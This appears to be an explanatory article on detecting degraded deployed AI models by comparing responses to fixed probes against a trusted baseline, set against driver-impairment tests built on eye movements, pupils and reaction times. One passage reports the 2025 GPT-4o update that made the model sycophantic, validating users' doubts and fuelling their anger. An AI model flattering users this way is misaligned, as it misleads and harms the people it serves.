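# Detecting Degraded AI Models with Fixed Probes and a Trusted Baseline, and the Limits of the Comparison with Driver Monitoring

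## Background: probes, baselines and the parts of a deployed AI model

Fixed-probe testing checks a system by repeatedly presenting the same input, called the probe, and comparing the responses with a baseline, which is a record from when the system was working properly. Some driver monitors work this way. Salti, Beery and Aluf (2022), in *An active approach towards monitoring and enhancing drivers' capabilities*, showed people in a car a known sequence of lights and judged their eye responses partly against each person's own sober record, aiming to detect impairment from any cause. In principle, the same method could be used on AI models that companies run as a service. The question is whether comparing a model's answers to fixed prompts with a trusted baseline can reveal that the model has become less capable, whatever the reason.

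Most customers use a large language model (a program that generates text) through an endpoint, a network address at which a provider serves a model under a given name. The provider can change the hardware, the software or the model itself without changing that name. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), developers, researchers and regulators rely on the model behind the name staying the same over time, but have had no practical way to check that it does.

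### From probe to alarm

The tester first records the baseline by sending the probe many times while the system is in a trusted state. Repeating the probe shows how much the responses vary when the system has not changed. Later, the tester sends the same probe again and measures the difference between the old and new responses as a single number, the distance from baseline. If that number exceeds a threshold, the test flags the system.

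Chauvin and colleagues use a single letter, "x", as their probe. They ask for one unit of text in reply and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely candidates for that unit. They average each candidate's log probability over the old sample and over the new one. The distance between the samples is the gap between a candidate's two averages, averaged across candidates.

Lowering the threshold can catch more cases of degradation but can also cause more false alarms. Suppose five tests on an unchanged model give distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five tests on a degraded copy give 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. A threshold of 7.5 flags none of the tests on the unchanged model, for a false alarm rate of zero, but only three of the five on the degraded copy, for a sensitivity of 60%. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 raises sensitivity to 100%, but it also flags one of the five tests on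 the unchanged model, for a false alarm rate of 20%.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it measures how well the distance separates the two groups without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen degraded case has a larger distance than a randomly chosen unchanged case. The example contains 25 pairs of one degraded and one unchanged case, and the degraded case has the larger distance in 23 of them, so the area is 23/25, or 0.92. In the other two pairs, the unchanged case has a distance of 7 and the degraded cases have distances of 5 and 6. Chance would give an area of 0.5. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates the groups perfectly.

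The area under the curve can make a test look better than it is in practice, because it includes thresholds that no one would use. In the example, the area is 0.92, but a tester who cannot accept false alarms gets only 60% sensitivity. The area also depends on which degraded cases are included. Chauvin and colleagues drew their curves by testing each of five open models against itself 1,000 times, and then against 58 altered copies, which they made by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The resulting area measures how well the test detects those alterations, and is weaker evidence of how well it would detect other faults.

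### Change, degradation and cause

A tester may want to know whether anything has changed, whether performance has fallen, or what caused the change. A distance from baseline can only indicate whether something has changed. To show that performance has fallen, the tester needs enough tasks with right and wrong answers to distinguish a real drop from chance.

A large change in a model's behavior can be harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit in part to rewards the company gave while training a "Nerdy" personality option. A probe that invited metaphors would have detected a departure from baseline, though the models had not become less able. An improvement would also register as a departure.

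Finding the cause takes a different kind of work, such as swapping one component at a time until the fault disappears. Cause-agnostic detection does not identify the cause, but it also does not require the tester to have foreseen the fault or collected examples of it. Chauvin and colleagues explicitly accept this trade-off. Their method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, on the grounds that any systematic difference can hurt someone who relied on the old behaviour, and they use an alarm to trigger a more laborious investigation. The trade-off is arguably better for drivers. A badly impaired driver should stop driving whether the cause is alcohol or lack of sleep, whereas the operator of a faulty model has to know which part to repair or else roll back everything that changed recently.

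### Weights, serving stack and harness

The parts of a deployed AI model fall into three layers. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that store what the model learned in training. A fixed set of weights is called a snapshot. The serving stack is the hardware, numerical formats, sampling code and routing that turn weights into answers. The harness is the product software around both. It supplies the model's instructions, manages its memory of the conversation, gives it tools and sets how much effort it spends on reasoning.

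A fault in any layer can make answers worse. On April 25, 2025 OpenAI put new weights behind GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, is that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The product kept its name throughout. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates since its launch.

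Even when a model's weights stay fixed, faults in the other two layers, the serving stack and the harness, can degrade its output. In late August 2025, a change to the sampling code in one of Anthropic's serving stacks exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In March 2026, a bug introduced in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive as a result. The bug affected neither the weights nor the API, the interface through which outside software calls the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A probe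 sent directly to the API would therefore have missed the bug. To cover all three layers, a tester has to send probes through the product that people use.

Several layers can also change at once. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran at high, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A developer who has never set the effort level and edits only the model's name therefore changes both the weights and the effort. A before-and-after comparison would then mix the two effects.

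### Tokens, temperature and the noise floor

None of this would be hard if an unchanged model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. It does not, and the reasons lie in how language models produce text. They write in tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a single character; for Claude a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving stack converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the probability of picking that token is

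$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 2 they move closer together, to 62% and 38%, and at 0.5 they spread to 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero the leading token takes everything, and by convention a setting of zero means that the software always picks the token with the highest probability. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

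A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, here −0.31 and −1.31. Log probabilities let a tester detect shifts too small to show in the text. If the leading token's probability slips from 73% to 71%, a handful of sampled answers will look the same, but the log probability falls from −0.31 to −0.34. Many providers withhold these figures. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models.

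Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but identical prompts can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

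This happens because computers round most such numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model performs a huge number of these sums for each token. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and every later token depended on that word.

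Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU), which can finish in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for language models, because a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits each time. It attributes the variation to batching instead. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual customer can see or control. The evidence for this explanation is good. When the lab's researchers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference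 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the makers of a widely used serving program, adopts the same explanation. The fix slows processing, however. On a smaller model, a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Like batching, the type of GPU can cause variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that different types of GPU add numbers in different orders even when the batch is the same, because the mathematical libraries choose different routines for each. A provider adds this source of variation when it routes successive requests to machines with different types of GPU.

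The noise floor is the spread that remains when nothing has changed, and a distance has to exceed it to be meaningful. It differs considerably between models. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for Meta's llama3.1-8b. Different wording sometimes changes the score. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers, on the 2024 problems of the AIME, a mathematics contest. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three of the 30 problems. A model of similar size that does not reason at length varied by under 2 points, presumably because shorter answers have fewer near-ties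 and less text for each one to affect. Computing in a 32-bit format instead of a 16-bit one nearly eliminated the variation on this test.

Temperature zero still helps where it is available. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses it on the reasoning that the remaining variation then affects only the few items where two options are nearly tied. But a growing number of models do not offer it. OpenRouter lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, and according to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's own API returns an error for any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting, but it has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports sending R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero. Both answers were correct, but the derivations differed and the amount of hidden reasoning varied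 by about 13%. With such models, sampling randomness adds to the rounding effects, so the tester has to average over more repeats to see a change of the same size.

The repeats should also cover the endpoint's normal range of conditions. Fifty requests in one quiet hour may all run at similar batch sizes on the same few machines, and a threshold set from them would then be too low for a busy afternoon. Chauvin and colleagues collected the kind of record a baseline needs when they tracked the log probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025 and saw them fluctuate around stable averages. Over several days, however, the prompt itself can change. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts a date into the instructions, so the full prompt changes at midnight even if the tester sends the same probe. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6%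 of prompts appear to diverge between types of GPU, and they had to fix the date before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

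## How eye movements, pupils and reaction times reveal an impaired driver

People, like models, vary from one test to the next, so a useful driver probe has to elicit a response that stays fairly steady in a sober, rested person but changes after alcohol or lack of sleep. Researchers have concentrated on rapid eye movements, the pupil's reaction to light and the time a person takes to press a button.

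### Saccades and the main sequence

A saccade is a rapid jump of the eyes from one point to another. People make three or four every second. To provoke one, a tester asks the person to look at a central point and then lights a target to one side. An eye tracker records how long the eyes take to start moving (the latency), how far they travel (the amplitude, in degrees) and the highest speed they reach (the peak velocity). Peak velocity is the hardest to measure because the movement is brief. According to Mulligan, Diaz-Piedra and Di Stasi, in *Oculomotor assessment of diurnal arousal variations*, a video tracker generally needs at least 500 frames a second to measure it, although 60 frames a second can be enough if the illumination flashes several times within each frame.

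Larger saccades reach higher speeds. Physiologists call this relation the main sequence, and a common formula for it is

$$V = V_{max}\left(1 - e^{-A/C}\right)$$

where $V$ is the peak velocity, $A$ is the amplitude, $V_{max}$ is the speed that very large saccades approach, and $C$ sets how quickly the curve levels off. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a rested driver has a $V_{max}$ of 500 degrees per second and a $C$ of 6 degrees. A 10-degree saccade then peaks near 406 degrees per second. If fatigue cuts $V_{max}$ by 10%, the same saccade peaks at 365. If this driver's usual spread is 15 degrees per second, the new value lies 2.7 standard deviations below baseline. With bell-shaped variation, chance alone would produce a value that low in only 3 or 4 of every 1,000 tests.

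The comparison has to allow for amplitude. In the example, the same rested driver making a jump of only 8 degrees would peak at 368, almost the same speed as the tired 10-degree jump. Saccades can shrink in this way in practice. In *Fatigue and Arousal Modulations Revealed by Saccade and Pupil Dynamics*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2022) had 28 people make saccades for about 45 minutes, and those aimed at a remembered target became smaller as well as slower. One remedy is to divide velocity by amplitude, as Zangemeister, Heesen and colleagues (2020) did in *Oculomotor Fatigue and Neuropsychological Assessments mirror Multiple Sclerosis Fatigue*. Division overcorrects somewhat because the curve of velocity against amplitude bends. The rested driver's ratio is 41 for the 10-degree jump and 46 for the 8-degree one. Fitting a line or curve through many saccades of different sizes is safer.

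Testers like saccade velocity partly because people cannot easily control it. A person decides where to look, but cells in the brainstem then fire the burst that drives the eye muscles, and the jump ends before vision can correct it. In a healthy person's recording from Zangemeister and colleagues, the jump took about 35 milliseconds. In an experiment that Stone, Tyson and colleagues (2019) describe in *Distinct pattern of oculomotor impairment associated with acute sleep loss and circadian misalignment*, people needed about 159 milliseconds to begin following a moving target. The lack of control also makes a slow baseline hard to fake. Velocity still depends on how alert a person is. Chen and colleagues found that saccades were faster for their size when the pupil was larger, which is a sign of arousal, so a driver startled by the test may look better than usual.

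Impairment probably slows saccades by weakening the brainstem burst, but the slowing is clearer in some kinds of saccade than in others. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, velocity declined reliably from trial to trial when people looked toward a remembered location, but the decline was not statistically significant when the target was still visible. This is a problem for driver monitoring, where the obvious probe is a light that the driver can see.

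### Pupils

Pupillometry is the measurement of pupil size and how it changes in response to light or mental effort. In a typical test, the person sits in the dark while an infrared camera records the pupil's resting diameter. The device then gives a brief flash, and the camera records the pupil's response. The latency is the delay before the pupil starts to shrink, and the amplitude is the difference between the resting diameter and the smallest diameter after the flash.

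Pupil size depends on the balance between the sympathetic nerves, which widen it, and the parasympathetic nerves, which narrow it. As people tire, the balance shifts and the resting pupil shrinks. Chen and colleagues saw this over their 45-minute session, along with weaker constriction after a flash. The two changes are not independent evidence, because a pupil that starts small has less room to shrink.

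Sleepiness also makes the pupils waver in size. A pupillometer sold as a "Fit-For-Duty" test measures this without presenting a stimulus. According to *Sleep Architecture and Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders of Seafarers on Board Merchant Ships*, the person wears blacked-out goggles for 11 minutes while the device computes an index of how much the pupil fluctuates. A value below 1.02 is normal, and 1.53 or more means "unfit for duty".

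Pupil size is hard to interpret because many things besides impairment affect it. Pupils narrow in bright light, widen with excitement and generally become smaller with age. Driving out of a tunnel into sunshine changes their size far more than fatigue would. Goggles can control the light during a test before a shift, but drivers can't wear them at the wheel.

Researchers have reported opposite effects of alcohol on pupil size. Didier, Cao and King (2025), in *The eyes have it*, gave 117 adults aged 40 to 65 alcohol in one session and a placebo in another, in random order, and found that alcohol widened their pupils. Brown, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance*, found smaller pupils at all four alcohol levels they tested. In slides titled *Oculometric Assessment of Mild Neural Impairment*, NASA's Lee Stone reports no change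 in the size of pupils or in their response to light at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07%.

The placebo-controlled result deserves the most weight on this point. Brown and colleagues tested everyone sober first, then at the highest alcohol level, then at lower levels as the alcohol wore off. Pupils shrank least at the highest level and more in the later drives. Fatigue from hours of testing could produce that pattern, because tired people's pupils shrink even without alcohol.

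### Button presses

The Detection Response Task, or DRT, measures how much spare attention a driver has. A small light or a vibrating motor gives a signal every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver responds by pressing a finger-mounted button against the steering wheel. The standard ISO 17488, *Road vehicles* (2016), counts a press as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. An earlier press is premature, because nobody reacts that fast, and a signal with no press by 2,500 milliseconds is a miss. The scores are the hit rate and the average response time for hits.

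Engineers developed the DRT to compare distractions such as phone calls and navigation systems. They run it with and without each distraction, and slower or missed responses indicate a heavier mental load. An impairment monitor could compare the same scores with a sober, rested baseline. But ISO warns that the results do not translate directly into crash risk. For example, watching a pedestrian for several seconds takes little mental effort but is still dangerous.

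Hit rate is a coarse measure of impairment. In the on-road study *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, drivers detected about 96% of the vibrations during manual driving. A severely impaired driver might miss many more, but a mildly impaired one would mainly be slower to respond.

The task also interferes with what it measures. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes a simulator experiment in which people tried to hold a steady highway speed. Their acceleration became more erratic when they had to respond to the signals, whether lights, vibrations or sounds. A probe that arrives every few seconds is therefore poorly suited to permanent use in a car. A language model handles each request separately, so a tester can probe it without affecting its answer to a customer's question in this way.

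The Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT) avoids the problem by taking place before the drive. The person watches a blank display and presses a button as soon as a signal appears. In the usual ten-minute version, the signals come at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A response slower than 500 milliseconds is a lapse, and a press without a signal is a false start. Sleep loss makes attention intermittent, and the task is deliberately monotonous, with unpredictable timing, to reveal the gaps.

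Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, studied a three-minute version of the test that air ambulance crews gave themselves at different points in their duty schedule. Twelve errors, counting lapses and false starts together, counted as a fail. Other researchers prefer to average response speeds, the reciprocals of the reaction times, as Pettersson, Feick and colleagues (2024) did in *Changes in oculomotor behavior and PVT reaction time during one night of sleep deprivation*. If someone responds nine times in 250 milliseconds and once in 2,500, the average reaction time is 475 milliseconds, which is not close to any of the ten responses. The average speed is 3.64 responses per second, equivalent to about 275 milliseconds. Average speed therefore reflects general slowing without being dominated by one lapse, and a separate count of lapses records the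 moments when the person was barely paying attention.

### Screening for sleep loss and low doses of alcohol

The FIT, or Fitness (or Functional) Impairment Tester, is a commercial device and the best-known attempt to turn the eye measures into a quick screening test. The person shifts their gaze between two lights that flash alternately, and then the device flashes a light to make the pupil constrict. The device records saccadic velocity, the pupil's diameter in the dark, and the latency and amplitude of the constriction. The test takes about a minute, according to Temme, St. Onge and Bleiberg (2016), in *A History of Mild Traumatic Brain Injury Affects Peripheral Pulse Oximetry during Normobaric Hypoxia*.

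The FIT, which labels each person "High Risk" or "Low Risk", did badly in a direct test of those labels. Dawkins, Watson and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of validity for novel biomedical instrument measuring fatigue, sleep deprivation and performance capacity*, kept 12 people awake for 48 hours and tested them every 4 hours. The device labelled none of them "High Risk" at the end, and its earlier labels looked random. Of the four measurements, only saccadic velocity showed any sign of tracking their fatigue.

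Yet the same four kinds of measurement carry some information about sleepiness. McClelland, Pilcher and Moore (2010), in *Oculomotor Measures as Predictors of Performance During Sleep Deprivation*, tested 26 people five times during an 18-hour stretch that included a night without sleep. Saccadic velocity, pupil diameter and constriction latency predicted how they did on the PVT. This is compatible with the failure of the FIT's labels, because a measurement can change as expected across a group and still be too noisy to classify one person from one test.

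Mulligan and colleagues used the FIT to test 11 people every hour over three working days, and found that saccadic velocity fell as each day went on. But when two of the researchers tested themselves repeatedly in quick succession, the standard deviation was about ten times the average hourly decline, so the decline over an eight-hour day is only 0.8 of a standard deviation. If the errors are independent, a tester would need about 23 tests in the morning and another 23 in the evening for the average decline to stand out as clearly as the 2.7 standard deviations in the earlier example. Part of this variation may come from amplitude, because the researchers could not establish whether the FIT adjusts for it.

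NASA's Ames Research Center got much finer resolution from a longer and more controlled test. Each person rests their chin and forehead on a support and watches a small target that jumps away from the center of a screen and then sweeps back across it. The target's direction, speed and starting time are unpredictable, and a run contains 90 or 180 trials. An eye tracker that samples 250 times a second separates smooth pursuit, the continuous movement that keeps the eyes on a moving object, from the catch-up saccades made when pursuit falls behind.

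In the alcohol experiment in *Differential saccade-pursuit coordination under sleep loss and low-dose alcohol* (Tyson, Flynn-Evans and Stone, 2023), 16 people kept a regular sleep schedule at home for three days and then spent two days in the laboratory. On each laboratory day, they completed three runs sober, drank enough to reach a peak blood alcohol concentration of about 0.02% or 0.06%, and completed 5 to 13 more runs. The researchers compared each person's runs after drinking with that person's own sober runs.

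According to Stone, pursuit deteriorated first, at a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.01%. Catch-up saccades grew larger from about 0.015%. The speed of saccades for their size was clearly abnormal by 0.035%, less than half the common legal limit of 0.08%. By 0.06%, the speed of pursuit relative to the target had fallen by about a quarter.

It is less clear whether these changes amount to degradation. Tyson and colleagues calculated how far the eyes fell behind because of slower pursuit and how much of that distance the extra saccades made up. After low doses of alcohol, the saccades made up nearly all of it, so the eyes still ended up in about the right place. The extra saccades do have a drawback, because vision blurs briefly during each one. The experiment shows that a good probe can detect alcohol well below the legal limit under laboratory conditions, but it measured tracking,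 not driving, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous such a driver would be.

### In-car cameras and police officers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, paid for a test of what a camera suitable for production cars could detect. Brown and colleagues put one in a driving simulator and had 36 people drive on simulated rural roads at night for about 25 minutes at a time. Everyone drove sober and then at breath-alcohol levels of 0.100, 0.085, 0.070 and 0.055 grams per 210 liters. The usual US limit is 0.08 on this scale. The camera measured eye opening, blinking, pupil size and gaze during the drives, without presenting a probe.

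The drivers weaved more after drinking. The standard deviation of their position in the lane was about 30 centimeters when they were sober and between 39 and 42 at the four alcohol levels. Their eyes also opened less, by 0.6 to 0.9 millimeters. Eye opening and the share of time spent looking at the center of the road were the only measures that helped predict alcohol at every threshold the researchers tried. Blinking changed with alcohol but was not significantly related to how well people drove, so the researchers dropped it from their models.

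A companion analysis, *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment...?* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026), compared the camera with police officers, who watched videos of the participants and rated them for signs of impairment.

| What the model had to predict | Camera | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Breath alcohol of 0.05 or more (area under ROC curve) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
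| Breath alcohol of 0.08 or more (area under ROC curve) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Weaving (share of variation explained) | 36% | 22% |

At the 0.08 threshold, neither scored much above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Matching the officers is therefore a modest achievement, and the officers had only video, without the smell of alcohol or a roadside test. Eichelberger and colleagues conclude that both models would need further confirmation if high accuracy matters.

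Even these figures may overstate how well the camera detects alcohol. Because the sober drive always came first, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of time on task. Weaving was worst at 0.070, the third of the four alcohol levels, rather than at 0.100, which may reflect such an effect. A camera that partly detects tiredness may be no worse as a safety device, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of tiredness from those of alcohol.

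### Where the rested, sober baseline comes from

Almost all of these measures need a record of the same person in good condition, and laboratories put more effort into getting one than car buyers would accept. Before their 24-hour sleep-loss experiment, Stone and colleagues had people spend 8.5 hours in bed every night for two weeks. The participants wore activity monitors, kept sleep diaries and left time-stamped voicemails when they went to bed and got up. The researchers then averaged two to five daytime runs in the laboratory into a baseline for each person. Even so, they had to exclude one of the 13 people who completed the study because his body clock was badly out of step with his usual waking time.

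Time of day complicates the baseline even for people who sleep well. Stone and colleagues found that saccade velocity varied by about 20% with the body clock, though they could not fully separate this from the effect of staying awake, which would have taken an experiment of 25 to 30 days. A mid-morning baseline could therefore make an ordinary late-night driver look impaired. That is partly correct, because people do drive worse at night, but it makes a single unimpaired state harder to define. A tester can record baselines at several different hours or, like Zangemeister and colleagues, test everyone between noon and 4 p.m., though the second option is of little use for night driving.

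Practice can offset the effects of fatigue, leaving a person's score almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that people started their saccades sooner as the session went on, presumably because they were getting used to the task, even as signs of fatigue increased. Temme and colleagues had each participant complete five practice trials on the FIT before recording anything, which helps but also lengthens a test whose main advantage is that it takes only a minute.

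The alternative to a personal baseline is a population norm, such as the pupil index of 1.53 or the twelve errors on the PVT. A norm can be used for a driver who has never been tested. Stone and colleagues argue that a practical test has to work this way, and they checked whether theirs could. They compared single runs after about 23 hours awake with the whole group's daytime runs, without matching runs to individuals. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.71 and 0.90 for the measures that had shown a clear effect. This is encouraging, but the group consisted of 12 healthy non-smokers aged 18 to 40 with regular sleeping habits, and ordinary drivers differ from one another far more.

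Those differences make impairment harder to detect against a population average, because a driver with naturally fast saccades could be badly impaired and still look average. Even in that uniform group, the slope relating saccade velocity to amplitude had a spread between people of about 15% of its average. If the same percentage held in the earlier example, people's peak velocities for a 10-degree saccade would have a standard deviation of about 61 degrees per second. The tired driver's drop of 41 degrees per second would then be only 0.7 standard deviations against the population, compared with 2.7 against a personal baseline.

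Brown and colleagues offer some support for personal baselines. Their general model explained 36% of the variation in weaving, and a model that also included the participant's identity and the stretch of road explained 56%. But some of that gain came from the road information, and the second model used data from all of each participant's drives, including the drunk ones. A real monitor would have only the driver's sober record.

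People also differ in how strongly impairment affects them. Only 7 of the 12 people whom Stone and colleagues kept awake showed a significant individual decline in saccade velocity. Didier and colleagues gave light drinkers and people who had drunk heavily for decades the same dose of alcohol for their weight. The heavy drinkers followed a moving target more smoothly than the light drinkers, but their saccades slowed just as much. A threshold that suits one person or measure may therefore be wrong for another.

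The most serious weakness is that a person may already be impaired when the baseline is taken, which is common in the jobs that most need monitoring. *Monitoring arousal levels among a warship crew* reports FIT tests on 26 sailors during a naval exercise, all of whom were sleeping less than six hours. Suppose the driver in the example had recorded a baseline after a bad week, with $V_{max}$ already down by 5%. The 10-degree saccade would have peaked at 385 degrees per second. If the peak later falls to 365, the drop is only 1.4 standard deviations, and the test would probably miss it, though it would have caught the same slowing against a rested baseline.

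Asking people how they feel does not solve this, because sleep-deprived people judge their own impairment poorly, as Stone and colleagues point out. Drinkers do too. Terence Tyson of the NASA team says in The Physiological Society's *Blood alcohol levels much lower than the legal limit impair hand-eye coordination* that most people feel fine after one drink although their coordination has measurably suffered. A population norm is cruder than a driver's own baseline, but it does not depend on the driver's state when first measured.

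## Whether one driver test can catch impairment from any cause

Alcohol and a night without sleep both slow the eyes' jumps and make the eyes worse at following a moving object, so one eye test can respond to either. Supporters of cause-agnostic detection think such a test can also respond to other causes of impairment.

### Why a single test might be enough

Alcohol, cannabis, medicines, sleep loss, illness and distress can all make someone drive badly, alone or in combination. A developer who built a separate detector for each would have to build another whenever a new drug appeared, whereas a monitor that learns what is normal needs only recordings of sober, rested people.

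One driver test could catch impairment from any cause if the various causes all impair the same few brain processes. Salti and colleagues base their version of this argument on predictive coding, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the error to correct its picture of the world. They argue that low vigilance, drugs, and mental or emotional strain all make this process less efficient. If they are right, a test of that efficiency would detect impairment without identifying its cause. Nobody has found a comparable shared pathway in AI models.

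Using a light that comes on at a known time and place also narrows the range of normal responses, which makes smaller departures detectable. Drivers otherwise look around for many reasons, and it is hard to tell from a camera recording of a glance to the left whether the driver is drifting off or has noticed a cyclist. Salti and colleagues also argue that drooping eyelids and a nodding head are late symptoms, because by then the driver may already be asleep.

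The fact that many causes make people drive worse does not show that those causes also affect what this probe measures. Two drivers can both drift out of their lane, one because of slow visual processing and the other because of brief lapses of attention, and a probe might detect only one of these problems.

### The ADAM CogTec study

Salti, Beery and Aluf all work for ADAM CogTec, whose system they were testing. Their probe was a changing sequence of LED lights, shown for 30 seconds at the edge of the person's field of view. A driver-monitoring camera recorded the person's eyes and posture, and the researchers later ran the recordings through a second camera system's software.

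In the alcohol and cannabis tests, participants sat beside the driver and made decisions about the drive over ten eight-hour shifts. On three shifts they drank until a breathalyzer showed 240 micrograms, presumably per liter of breath, which would be about 0.05 on the US scale. On another three they smoked a cannabis cigarette. In the fatigue test, participants drove the car themselves, also over ten eight-hour shifts, and rated their own sleepiness.

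The researchers trained three kinds of one-class classifier on each person's sober recordings alone. The first draws a boundary around the normal responses. The second splits the data at random and flags responses that can be isolated in a few splits. The third flags responses where normal data are sparse. The researchers also trained a binary classifier to separate impaired from sober responses, using recordings of every participant except the one being tested. All the classifiers had equal weight in the final decision.

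| Condition | First camera system | Second camera system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober: false alarm rate | 5% (36 people) | 20% (29) | 7% (29) |
| Alcohol: accuracy | 83% (21) | 85% (16) | 85% (18) |
| Cannabis: accuracy | 64% (13) | 70% (14) | 80% (11) |
| Fatigue: accuracy | 100% (2) | 100% (2) | 100% (2) |
| Overall: accuracy | 77% (36) | not given | 83% (29) |

The headline result is 77% accuracy with 5% false alarms. "Accuracy" seems to mean sensitivity here, because averaging the first system's results for alcohol, cannabis and fatigue, weighted by number of participants, gives 77% without including the sober sessions. The text reports 31 participants, but the table lists 36. The three groups add up to 36, so the table probably counts twice anyone who took both alcohol and cannabis.

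The fatigue result means very little, because a detector that was right half the time would get both people right in one attempt out of four. A separate analysis of decline over long drives reached 81% in eight people, but it used binary classification. The alcohol and cannabis results come from more people, but they were passengers. A driver has to keep watching the road and may respond differently to lights at the edge of vision.

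The figures are also less reliable because Salti and colleagues left out people whose checks came out right and wrong equally often, which removed some of the hardest cases. The false alarm rate also rose from 5% to 20% when different software processed the recordings, so it depends heavily on the eye tracker as well as on the driver.

The most important problem is that the binary classifier had already been trained on data from other people who were drunk, high or tired, so the study can show at most that the system works on a new person. To show that it works on a new cause, the researchers could have removed every cannabis recording from the training data and then tested the system on cannabis, or reported how the one-class classifiers did alone, but they did neither. Three of the four kinds of classifier were trained only on sober data and may have been responsible for most of the detections,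 but the published results do not show whether they were.

Even with this help, the first camera system detected alcohol much more often than cannabis. Cannabis may affect eye responses less, or it may have impaired the participants less. The study measured breath alcohol but reports no comparable measure of the cannabis dose, so its data don't show which explanation is right.

### Alcohol and sleep loss leave different traces

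NASA's eye-tracking experiments show in more detail how causes differ. Tyson and colleagues compared the low-dose alcohol results with those of three sleep experiments that used the same moving-target test. One was the 24-hour sleep-loss experiment by Stone and colleagues. In another, nine people stayed awake just as long but took a small caffeine pill every hour during the night. In the third, 12 people spent one week on a five-hour sleep schedule and another on a nine-hour schedule.

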